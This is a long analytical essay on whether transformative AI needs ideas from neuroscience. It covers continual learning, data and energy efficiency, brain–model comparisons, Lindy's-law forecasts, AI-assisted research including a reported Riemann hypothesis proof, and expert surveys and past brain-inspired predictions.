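An employee can draw on years of experience, but the largest inputs that LLMs accepted in early 2026 could hold roughly 28 working days of what a person reads and hears. Those inputs were around two million fragments of text, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Someone who reads and hears 150 words a minute for six hours a day takes in 54,000 words, or about 72,000 fragments.

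Zador and colleagues propose that AI systems copy the brain's division of labour. The hippocampus can store an episode after one exposure, and it stores different episodes in largely separate neurons, so a new memory does little damage to old ones. The cortex learns slowly, and during sleep the brain replays recent episodes mixed with older ones, which lets the cortex extract what they have in common. Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine control when and how much each region learns.

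Byrnes gives a reason to think that LLMs can't pick up continual learning by imitating people. In his thought experiment, DeepMind's Atari program starts with random weights and improves over a million steps of Breakout. A transformer learns to predict every move in the record of that play, and its weights are then frozen. It can copy the moves it saw, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million steps, as the original would. The original improved by changing its weights repeatedly, each change building on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce that process in its activations. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would find the learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can find only the closest match among the calculations its layers can perform.

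Byrnes thinks the same applies when LLMs imitate people. They can write like someone who has studied a new subject for a month, but can't reproduce the process that changed that person. He suggests training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks as input. Nobody has run this test, but he predicts that the model could not extend the subject, because eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices, and a model has a fixed number of layers in which to build one concept on another.

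Critics reply that a model can write down a partial insight and read it back, so the number of steps it can take in sequence grows with the length of its notes. Byrnes regards the notes as just more textbook, which the model has to make sense of from scratch because its weights haven't changed. The critics think reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can absorb, though they admit this may be very inefficient. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind reported that a transformer trained on other programs' learning histories could learn new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes objects that the tasks were too similar to show this. A better experiment would train the transformer on histories that end before the other programs reach their best scores, then test whether it could improve beyond that point.

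Byrnes's argument is persuasive about frozen models, but it doesn't rule out a developer writing a program that changes an LLM's weights after release, which Byrnes accepts may be possible. The LLM would then learn through the program rather than by imitation, and the argument doesn't imply that the idea for the program has to come from studying the brain.

Developers usually leave the weights unchanged and instead lengthen the input, let the model search stored documents, or have it keep written notes. These methods preserve facts well, but the model has to interpret its notes again each time, and only a limited amount fits in the input.

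Other methods do change the weights, often through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a large table of weights *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, only 320,000 numbers need training, or 0.3% as many. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material about a passage and train on it in this way. The share of questions it could answer without seeing the passage rose from 33% to 47%, but each new passage damaged its memory of earlier ones. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces the *B* and *A* for it, without the usual training.

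Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, is closest to the biological proposal. Some of its layers change quickly in response to new information and others slowly, which its inventors compare to fast and slow brain waves. HOPE, a model built this way, beat ordinary transformers on several tests, but its largest version had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

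Forgetting may be the easier part of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models forget less than the small networks in which researchers first studied forgetting, partly because their updates for different tasks overlap less. Transformer mentions some evidence to the contrary. In any case, LLMs go through several very different stages of training without losing most of what they learned earlier. The continual learning essay describes a greater weakness in cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier, as it does for a mathematician. It considers whether notes, retrieval and occasional retraining will be enough once combining them takes few resources, or whether something more fundamental has to change. The results so far don't settle which is right.

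### Learning from less data

Recordings from wearable devices suggest that a typical child hears about 12,000 adult words a day, or 57 million in 13 years. An LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) processes about 15 trillion words, some 260,000 times as many. The gap has widened as developers increased their training data from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025.

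These figures show how much text developers use, which may be more than a network needs. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest since 2023, tests what a model can learn from 100 million words, a generous estimate of what a 13-year-old has heard. In the first year, the winners outscored some models that had been trained on trillions of words. The contest mostly measures grammar and basic language understanding, so the result doesn't show that 100 million words can produce a modern LLM. But it suggests that learning a language takes far less text than learning most of what people have written in it.

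The later rounds give some hints about what makes learning efficient. The 2024 winner learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones, which fits Marblestone's suggestion that learning to predict in many directions is useful. In 2025 the organisers limited how often a model could reread its text and let some entrants learn from a larger model's feedback. New training tasks and new architectures again tended to do best. In the first round, most attempts to imitate a child's curriculum by starting with simple text failed. This is weak evidence against Marblestone's other suggestion, that the brain's advantage is its curriculum, because a sequence of texts is a crude substitute for evolved rewards.

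One objection to the comparison is that children also see, touch and act. To test how much sight can contribute, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network in 2024 on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the words the child heard. The network picked the right picture out of four for 62% of test items, compared with the 25% expected by chance. So a small amount of a child's experience is enough to link some words to objects. However, in BabyLM's 2024 round, no entrant that used images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline, so adding images hasn't yet made up for a shortage of words.

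Children also inherit structure from evolution. Zador and colleagues suggest giving networks a similar start by generating their initial weights from compact rules, much as a genome encodes a brain's wiring, instead of choosing them at random. But if inherited structure explains much of children's efficiency, perhaps an LLM's pretraining should be compared to evolution, and the fair test is how quickly the trained model learns something new.

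AI has improved a lot on that test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of Chollet's third ARC-AGI test, where leading models had started below 1%. It also needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. It got both results with special software that OpenAI had supplied, and scored 62.7% with the standard software. The games are also small and predictable. Still, a model with frozen weights can now learn some new tasks from less experience than a person needs, as long as everything it has to remember fits in its input.

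### Energy

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is about 9,500 times the 5.3 megawatt-hours that a brain, running on 20 watts, uses in 30 years. But a developer trains the model once for all its users. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy comes to half a kilowatt-hour each, which a brain uses in 25 hours.

An AI system in use can need less energy than a brain for the same task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini took 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and few people could write a good page in that time. The machine can lose this advantage on long tasks. A child can do the task in Robocurve's bottle experiment in seconds, but the AI processing cost $164 per attempt, and still cost $13 with the improved software.

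The brain saves energy by computing only when signals arrive, so few of its neurons fire at any moment. It also stores information in the synapses that use it, while a conventional chip spends most of its energy moving data to and from memory. Intel's Loihi 2 chip imitates the brain with artificial neurons that stay idle until a spike arrives. But developers already save energy without such chips by running only part of a network on each fragment of input and using less precise numbers. Google's 33-fold energy saving also came from ordinary engineering.

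Energy is also a small part of the cost of training. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, 50 gigawatt-hours costs $4 million, while Zador and colleagues put the total cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions. A shortage of power stations can delay new data centres, but a more efficient brain-like chip would not by itself let AI do anything new.

### Do language models represent language as brains do?

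If brains and LLMs differ so much in how they learn, they might be expected to represent language differently too. Researchers test this by recording a person's brain activity for a set of sentences and giving the same sentences to an LLM. They then fit a formula that predicts the brain's response *y* from the list of numbers *h* inside the model:

*y* ≈ *Mh* + *c*

The researchers fit the table *M* and the constant *c* on some sentences, then test the formula on others. Because recordings are noisy, they divide the resulting correlation by the highest correlation the noise allows. If the correlation is 0.24 and the highest possible is 0.32, the score is 75%.

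Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way in 2021. The best models predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted in some sets of recordings, and models better at guessing the next word generally matched the brain better. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients listening to a podcast, and found signs of the next word before the patients heard it. In 2023 Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues scanned 304 people and found that some areas of the cortex seem to anticipate several words ahead, further than an LLM's training task requires. Gros suggests that the brain may also use rewards to refine such predictions, but while learning them rather than in a separate later stage.

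A match shows that the numbers in the model contain information that also affects the brain's response, but not that the brain learned to represent language in the same way or for the same purpose. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that networks trained for other jobs, such as translation, also predict brain activity well, perhaps because many tasks need the same features of language. Some matches are also misleading. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that on several popular sets of recordings, simple features such as a sentence's length and position account for much of the score.

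Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words matches the brain about as well as one trained on far more. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the match improves with a model's grasp of grammar and levels off early in training, while the model's knowledge and reasoning continue to improve. So the similarity is mainly about language itself, which LLMs already handle well. Because this similarity is about as likely whether or not the brain has a better learning algorithm, it should hardly change anyone's credence that AI is missing an idea.

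### Does AI need to close the gaps first?

An AI that learns inefficiently can compensate with volume, because its copies share what they learn. Suppose a person needs *h* hours of practice for a job and an AI needs *k* times as many. If the AI can do the job in *N* places, it needs *kh*/*N* hours of practice per place, which is less than *h* whenever *N* is greater than *k*. If *h* is 1,000, *k* is 10,000 and *N* is a million, the AI needs ten million hours in total but only ten per place. Poor sample efficiency therefore need not delay transformative AI for common jobs, provided that developers can obtain that much practice, which is easier for programming than for plumbing.

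The physical gap matters more, though how much depends on the definition of transformative AI. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman calculated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that did all of this work but no physical work would narrowly miss Karnofsky's second condition, which requires most full-time jobs or more than half of total wages. It could still meet the first by doing the work of scientists, with people handling the physical tasks. Suppose AI did the 46% for free and everyone moved to the other 54%. Output would rise to 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times its original level. (This treats wages as a measure of the work needed and assumes that neither kind of work can replace the other.) Over ten years that would be growth of about 6% a year, enough to meet the economists' threshold for a decade, but growth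 would then slow unless machines also took over physical work.

A large volume of training helps least with things that exist in only one place, such as a firm's clients, old software and unwritten rules. Copies of an AI working elsewhere cannot practise on them, so the AI has to learn them on the job, and they may not fit into its input and notes. That could explain why no model in Hong's trial met the standard for an employee, even though models do so well on self-contained problems. If much of the economy depends on this kind of knowledge, the lack of continual learning is the gap most likely to hold transformative AI back.

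Others think AI may not need continual learning. In Transformer, the researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to give results indistinguishable from human learning, and Zvi says LLMs could still transform the world even if they stayed near their level at the time he wrote. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. The most important of these goals is AI research. Some of Byrnes's critics argue that it needs little learning of the deep kind he describes, because its basic concepts are already in the training data and many easy improvements remain. If they are right, Cotra's argument about automated AI researchers applies to continual learning too, and AI that cannot yet learn on the job could help develop AI that can.

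## How long a missing idea would take to find

Even if transformative AI requires a new idea, researchers could find that idea next year or next century. People who think LLMs will never be enough often conclude that transformative AI is decades away, but that conclusion needs a separate argument about how long the search will take.

### Lindy's law

In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to estimate the wait for the next major advance in AI. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the next advance of that size may be about nine years away.

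The rule follows from one assumption. Let *t* be the time since the last advance and *T* the whole gap between that advance and the next. If today is a random moment in the gap, the fraction already over, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than *x* years if *T* is greater than *t* + *x*, which means that *t*/*T* is less than *t*/(*t* + *x*). So

P(wait > *x*) = *t*/(*t* + *x*)

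With *t* = 9, the chance of waiting more than 3 years is 9/12, or 75%, so the 25th percentile is 3 years. The median is 9 years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25th percentile is about 5 years and the median 16. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another such advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. That is about when people who think LLMs will be enough expect AGI.

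Another version of Lindy's law gives shorter waits. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), an astronomy paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to age. If the average wait equals the time already elapsed, *t*, the chance of waiting more than *x* years is (*t*/(*t* + *x*))². For *t* = 9, the median wait is 3.7 years and the 25th percentile is 1.4 years.

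The choice of reference class, meaning which past advances count as comparable, matters even more. Alexander's own list of landmarks continues past the transformer to the reasoning models of 2024. Someone who expects the missing idea to come from the brain could instead count from 1980, when Fukushima built the last clear success of that kind.

| Comparable advance | Year | 25th percentile | Median | Chance within 10 years |
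|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Convolutional network | 1980 | 15 years | 46 years | 18% |

The formula doesn't determine which row to use. None of the rows quite fits, because someone who thinks AI lacks continual learning is waiting for a particular idea, and the next advance as big as the transformer might solve a different problem.

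Today may also not be a random moment in the gap, because far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Alexander thinks this growth will more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound. In a related model that Epoch AI explains, Tom Davidson measures the search in researcher-years as well as calendar years. If, for illustration, the number of researchers has grown by 25% a year since 2017 and continues to do so, they will do as much work in the next 2.8 years as they have since 2017, so the median wait becomes 2.8 years. But most of the newcomers are improving LLMs, and Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as LLMs keep getting better. The search for a replacement may therefore have grown much less.

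Putting the idea to use after its discovery could also take years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies would not have to do again because they already have the data centres. This is plausible for an idea that suits existing chips, but one that doesn't could take much longer. Suitable hardware for the convolutional network arrived more than thirty years after the network was invented.

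### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, based its forecast on the number of ideas still missing. Its model assumes that AI advances through insights that let machines do more without using more resources. As Epoch AI describes it, the group listed past insights that it judged at least as important as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to their running total since 1945. Users enter their beliefs about what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found. For example, if researchers had found 40 insights in 80 years and needed 10 more, finding them at that rate would take another 20 years.

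Users who don't want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves some probability for a very large number of missing insights. The model's output, as reported by Epoch AI and partly interpolated, is a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median date is after the year 3000.

Alexander's forecast uses nearly the same mathematics, though it looks completely different. If insights arrive at a steady rate and the total number needed follows a Pareto distribution, the chance of waiting more than *x* years is (*t*/(*t* + *x*))ᵏ, where *t* is the time since 1945. A smaller *k* makes very large totals more likely. Setting *k* to about 0.23 comes close to the published figures for 2050 and 2100 and puts the median after 3000. With *k* = 1, as in Alexander's formula, the median wait would be about 80 years. The rest of the difference comes from measuring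 *t* from 1945 instead of 2017.

Epoch AI's staff gave this model only 3% of the weight when they combined five models. They point out that the steady rate could be too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. A more basic weakness is that a list of past insights doesn't show how many are left. The model also leaves out progress from compute, which is a serious fault in a general forecast but matters less when estimating how long AI would take if compute isn't enough.

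### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that the kind of AI he expects to replace LLMs would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between about 2030 and 2050. He based this estimate on his own judgement rather than a formula.

He argues that finding the idea could take only five years, since developers went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. They had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts on the way, and their successors will start with both. He argues that it could also take 25 years, because simple ideas can escape notice for a long time. Travellers carried suitcases for decades before anyone put wheels on them, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He admits that such cases are rare when a discovery would be very profitable. He doubts that anyone will succeed within five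 years, based on his impression of current research.

The GPT-4 example supports a short wait less than it seems to. Developers already had the transformer by 2018, so the example shows how quickly they can exploit an idea rather than find one. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations built on them are toys. But until recently, few researchers could afford experiments with as much compute as a brain uses while growing up, so decades of failure are weaker evidence for a long wait than they would otherwise be.

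Byrnes writes that nobody, himself included, knows when the new kind of AI will come, and that he can't rule out a date on either side of his range. He spends little time on the question because he thinks people should prepare for both 5 and 25 years. He also doesn't say what probability he means by "probably". Alexander's formula with *t* = 9 gives a 38% chance of a wait between 5 and 25 years, 36% of a shorter one and 26% of a longer one. "Probably" normally means more than 50%, so Byrnes is more confident in the range than the formula would justify, and the reasons he gives don't support much extra confidence.

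### From the idea to a working system

Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like AI does anything impressive, up to 30 person-years of further research would produce superintelligence, in two years at most and possibly in a single training run. In the comments under his essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that reaching superintelligence from that point would probably take six months to a few years, and possibly a decade.

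Greenblatt expects a weaker version of the new AI to come first. It might need a thousand times more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime, and developers would probably combine it with LLMs, so its benefits would appear as part of the existing trend. He adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took years to develop.

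Byrnes replies that an incomplete version wouldn't do anything LLMs can't, so hardly anyone would notice it. LLMs become useful early because they imitate what people write. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding without imitating people, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go, and the same abilities that got it there would soon take it further. Another commenter compares this to copying a steam engine part by part, where the copy may not run until the last part is in place.

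Greenblatt answered that developers could also train the new system on human text, which would make it useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that this would help. A person who hears an unfamiliar claim may ask what it means, and Byrnes thinks a reflex to repeat the claim would get in the way of learning. He concedes that predicting what other people will say is useful, but distinguishes this from copying them. Greenblatt also noted that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimated that going from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

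Past advances fit Greenblatt's account better. Convolutional networks read digits long before they could recognise objects in photographs, and developers have already combined Mamba with the transformer's attention layers. A learning algorithm from the cortex could be an exception, but Byrnes's only reason to expect that is his theory of the brain.

They also disagree about whether existing neuroscience would speed up the last steps. Byrnes expects a "neuroscience overhang", in which about 100,000 published papers will supply the remaining tricks once people broadly understand how the brain solves problems. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, because making the new algorithm as efficient as the brain would itself take a lot of research. The history of dopamine research partly supports Byrnes, because temporal-difference learning explained recordings that had puzzled neuroscientists.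 But his prediction depends on researchers using the details of old experiments to improve an algorithm, which is harder than using an algorithm to explain those experiments.

Whether Greenblatt or Byrnes is right about this stage changes the expected date by only a few years, much less than the uncertainty about when anyone will find the idea. It matters more for how much warning people would get. If Greenblatt is right, forecasters will probably see a weaker brain-like system first, and the lack of one today makes transformative AI by this route less likely in the next year or so. If Byrnes is right, the lack of one is almost no evidence against transformative AI arriving that soon.

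### The Riemann hypothesis

AI might find the missing idea itself, though Byrnes doubted this in 2025. He predicted that LLMs would help researchers as Google and programming libraries do, but would not become researchers themselves. In the same essay, he explained why nobody had found the brain's algorithm by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, but one might turn out to be simple once found.

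On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he and Claude had found together. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, while Claude proposed and developed arguments and did more of the work towards the end. One step of the proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry information from one family of mathematical functions to another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the length of the chain.

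The result doesn't refute what Byrnes said about hard problems, since this one resisted mathematicians for 167 years. It also doesn't show that the answer was simple, because the proof has 17 million lines of computer code and Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. But a version of 76,000 lines followed five days later, so a much shorter argument existed.

It does count against Byrnes's comparison of LLMs with Google, and against his view that frozen weights keep LLMs from building one new concept on another. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira that an LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doubted that it could build on the concept for months if it could keep what it had learned only in its input. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced over 250,000 pages.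 At 400 words a page, that is over 100 million words, so Claude and Alpöge built on far more material than Claude could read at once. It is unclear how much of this Claude could have done without Alpöge's guidance.

They also had an advantage that a search for a learning algorithm lacks, because a computer can check a mathematical proof. They wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written this checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Claude could make mistakes without harming the result, and could build on any step that passed without proving it again.

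A new learning algorithm is harder to check. Researchers can train a network with it and measure the result, but a small test can mislead them. Much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, appears only at large scale. If one proposal in 10,000 is right, finding it costs about $10,000 at $1 per check, but about $1 billion if each check is a $100,000 training run. AI researchers also have no agreed test for learning as well as a person does, whereas mathematicians have known since 1859 exactly what they must prove to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

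### AI doing AI research

AI already does much of the routine work of machine learning. According to OpenAI's November figures, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents finished unaided rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, and the agents also improved rapidly on the two-to-four-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models.

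OpenAI warned that these figures overstate the improvement if researchers have become better at choosing what to delegate. The figures also measure how well agents carry out research, not how well they decide what to investigate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's September data, which show agents helping at every stage of research but rarely doing the high-level planning.

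OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas had come from, and their answers are better evidence about finding a missing idea. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas.

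These contributions improved an existing kind of model, so they don't show that AI can find a principle the whole field lacks. But AI contributed noticeably more to the ideas from one model to the next, and one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, an estimate based on how long people took to find earlier ideas will probably be too long.

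### Would neuroscience speed up too?

OpenAI's figures cover only machine learning, and AI probably speeds up neuroscience less. An AI agent can write and test a learning algorithm in an afternoon, but a mouse takes weeks to learn a task, no matter how quickly a computer analyses the recordings.

The difference matters because slow steps limit the whole project. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

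1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

AI could change each field's chance of finding the missing idea first. As an invented example, suppose AI does computer work five times as fast as people do, and that such work makes up 80% of a machine-learning project but 30% of a neuroscience project. The machine-learning project would go 2.8 times as fast as before, and the neuroscience project 1.3 times. If brain research would otherwise have a 20% chance of finding the idea first, and each field's chance of finding it in a given year rises in proportion to its speed, that 20% would fall to about 11%.

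AI could help neuroscience more than this if the important clue is already in published papers and recordings. Agents could search them, turn each promising mechanism into code and test it as quickly as any other algorithm. AI that corrects errors in neuron tracing would also remove the largest cost of mapping a mouse brain. But if the clue lies in how synapses change while an animal learns, and nobody has recorded it yet, researchers will still have to wait for the animal to learn.

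## What experts have predicted and how their predictions turned out

Many surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will match people, but few have asked what it will take to build such machines. Some researchers have staked a career or a company on a prediction about brain-inspired AI, and most of those predictions are now old enough to judge.

### Surveys about what AI needs

The survey closest to the subject, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), dates from the start of the deep learning boom. Müller and Bostrom contacted 549 people between November 2012 and spring 2013, and 170 replied. Those contacted were participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Respondents chose the research approaches that "might contribute the most" to machines able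 to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. "Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience" got 42.0%, artificial neural networks 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Almost a third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

The 42% is weaker support for neuroscience than it looks. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and the percentages add up to 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Some also answered carelessly. Almost 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 1.2% said the chance of such machines would never reach 10%. Neuroscientists hardly took part. The results page at PT-AI, the philosophy conference's site, lists three respondents from biology, physiology or neuroscience and 107 from computer science. The question also did not cover whether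 a discovery about the brain was necessary, or likely to come before rival advances.

The ranking was a poor forecast. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together produced today's language models, but respondents ranked all three below cognitive science and neuroscience. AlexNet had combined the three only weeks or months earlier.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts received replies from 738 machine-learning researchers, 17% of those contacted. It asked some of them to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost over a past decade with less of one input. The median answer was 60% if hardware prices had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, 50% with half the algorithmic progress, 50% with half the work on training data, 35% with half the funding and 25% with half the researchers. If each input had contributed a separate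 share of progress, the losses from halving each one in turn would add up to 50%, but the medians add up to 220%. Respondents either thought that each input is of little use without the others or misread the question.

The larger 2023 survey makes misreading more plausible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the answers of 2,778 researchers, who again ranked cheaper hardware first but put algorithms at the bottom with researcher effort. Grace and colleagues saw suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%. In any case, "algorithms" here covers every conceptual advance, whether it came from neuroscience, mathematics or a lucky experiment, and the question was about the last decade rather than the next.

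Sceptics of scaling most often quote a survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The sample was 475 people, two thirds of them academics, and the panel finished its work in spring 2025. The question was about scaling and left out engineering, so someone who expected AGI to come from combining scaling with reinforcement learning, better memory and better tools could reasonably have answered "unlikely". It also set no date and did not cover whether AI could transform the economy without being AGI.

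The same respondents favoured symbolic methods over neuroscience as the missing ingredient. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would work with explicit rules and symbols as well as learned weights. Neuroscience came up in connection with robots. AAAI (2025) reports that 80% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI found it helpful to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Only 31% of the sample chose to answer those questions, so the 80% is about 118 people, and "helpful" is a weaker claim than others have made for brain research.

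In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language researchers about a more testable prediction. About 60% agreed that at least one of the five most cited systems of 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from specific findings in linguistics or cognitive science. Only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques would solve practically every important problem in their field. The first forecast has four years left, but no leading language model so far has taken clear inspiration from such findings.

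Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of neuroscientists whether AI needs their discoveries. The closest survey, which Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation. The median respondent gave roughly a 40% chance that someone could emulate a brain from its preserved structure alone, and expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

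Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from a 2006 AI conference at Dartmouth College that asked when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 110 people who voted, 12 said within ten years, which was wrong. Another 44 said more than fifty years and 15 said never, together making up 54% of the votes. That is discouraging for forecasts that depend on neuroscience, though an engineer who wants one useful principle needs to understand much less than the whole architecture.

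### Survey dates

Dates are easier to collect, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the people who answered the 2023 question about machines outperforming humans at every task gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The combined date for a 50% chance was 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

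The forecasts also change abruptly. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT's release. The journal version of the study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers later pushed back their dates for 15 of 18 individual tasks from the 2016 survey, even though they had become more optimistic about AI doing all tasks.

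The most recent large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, is 2047.

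People who quote the 2050 date tend to leave out the condition. If we treat the medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The definition is also strict, since AI could transform the economy while still losing to the best professionals in some occupations. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the question of a missing ingredient, but its summary of the main findings covers only dates and effects.

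### People who looked to the brain

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed, working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship programmes, each with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram soon lost control of it. In 2015 his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, but a human brain has nearly three million times as many.

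The lack of measurements of the brain was a bigger obstacle than slow computers. In 2013 a Japanese supercomputer simulated 1.7 billion very simple neurons, though it took 40 minutes to simulate one second of their activity. But its programmers had connected those neurons at random, because nobody knew the real connections of a human brain, the strengths of its synapses or the rules by which they change. Markram had a plan for getting computers but no comparable plan for getting these measurements. The project did produce useful brain atlases and shared software. His failure is evidence against early dates for copying a brain, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody will find a useful principle in one.

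Jeff Hawkins argued in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, that AI had failed because its researchers ignored the brain, and that a theory of the cortex would lead to truly intelligent machines. He was right that prediction would be central, but the machines that showed this were trained on text by people who had no theory of the cortex. Numenta, which he founded in 2005 to build on his ideas and replace conventional neural networks, sold software that detected anomalies in the behaviour of computer servers. By 2023 it was selling a way to run transformers, which are conventional neural networks, faster on ordinary processors.

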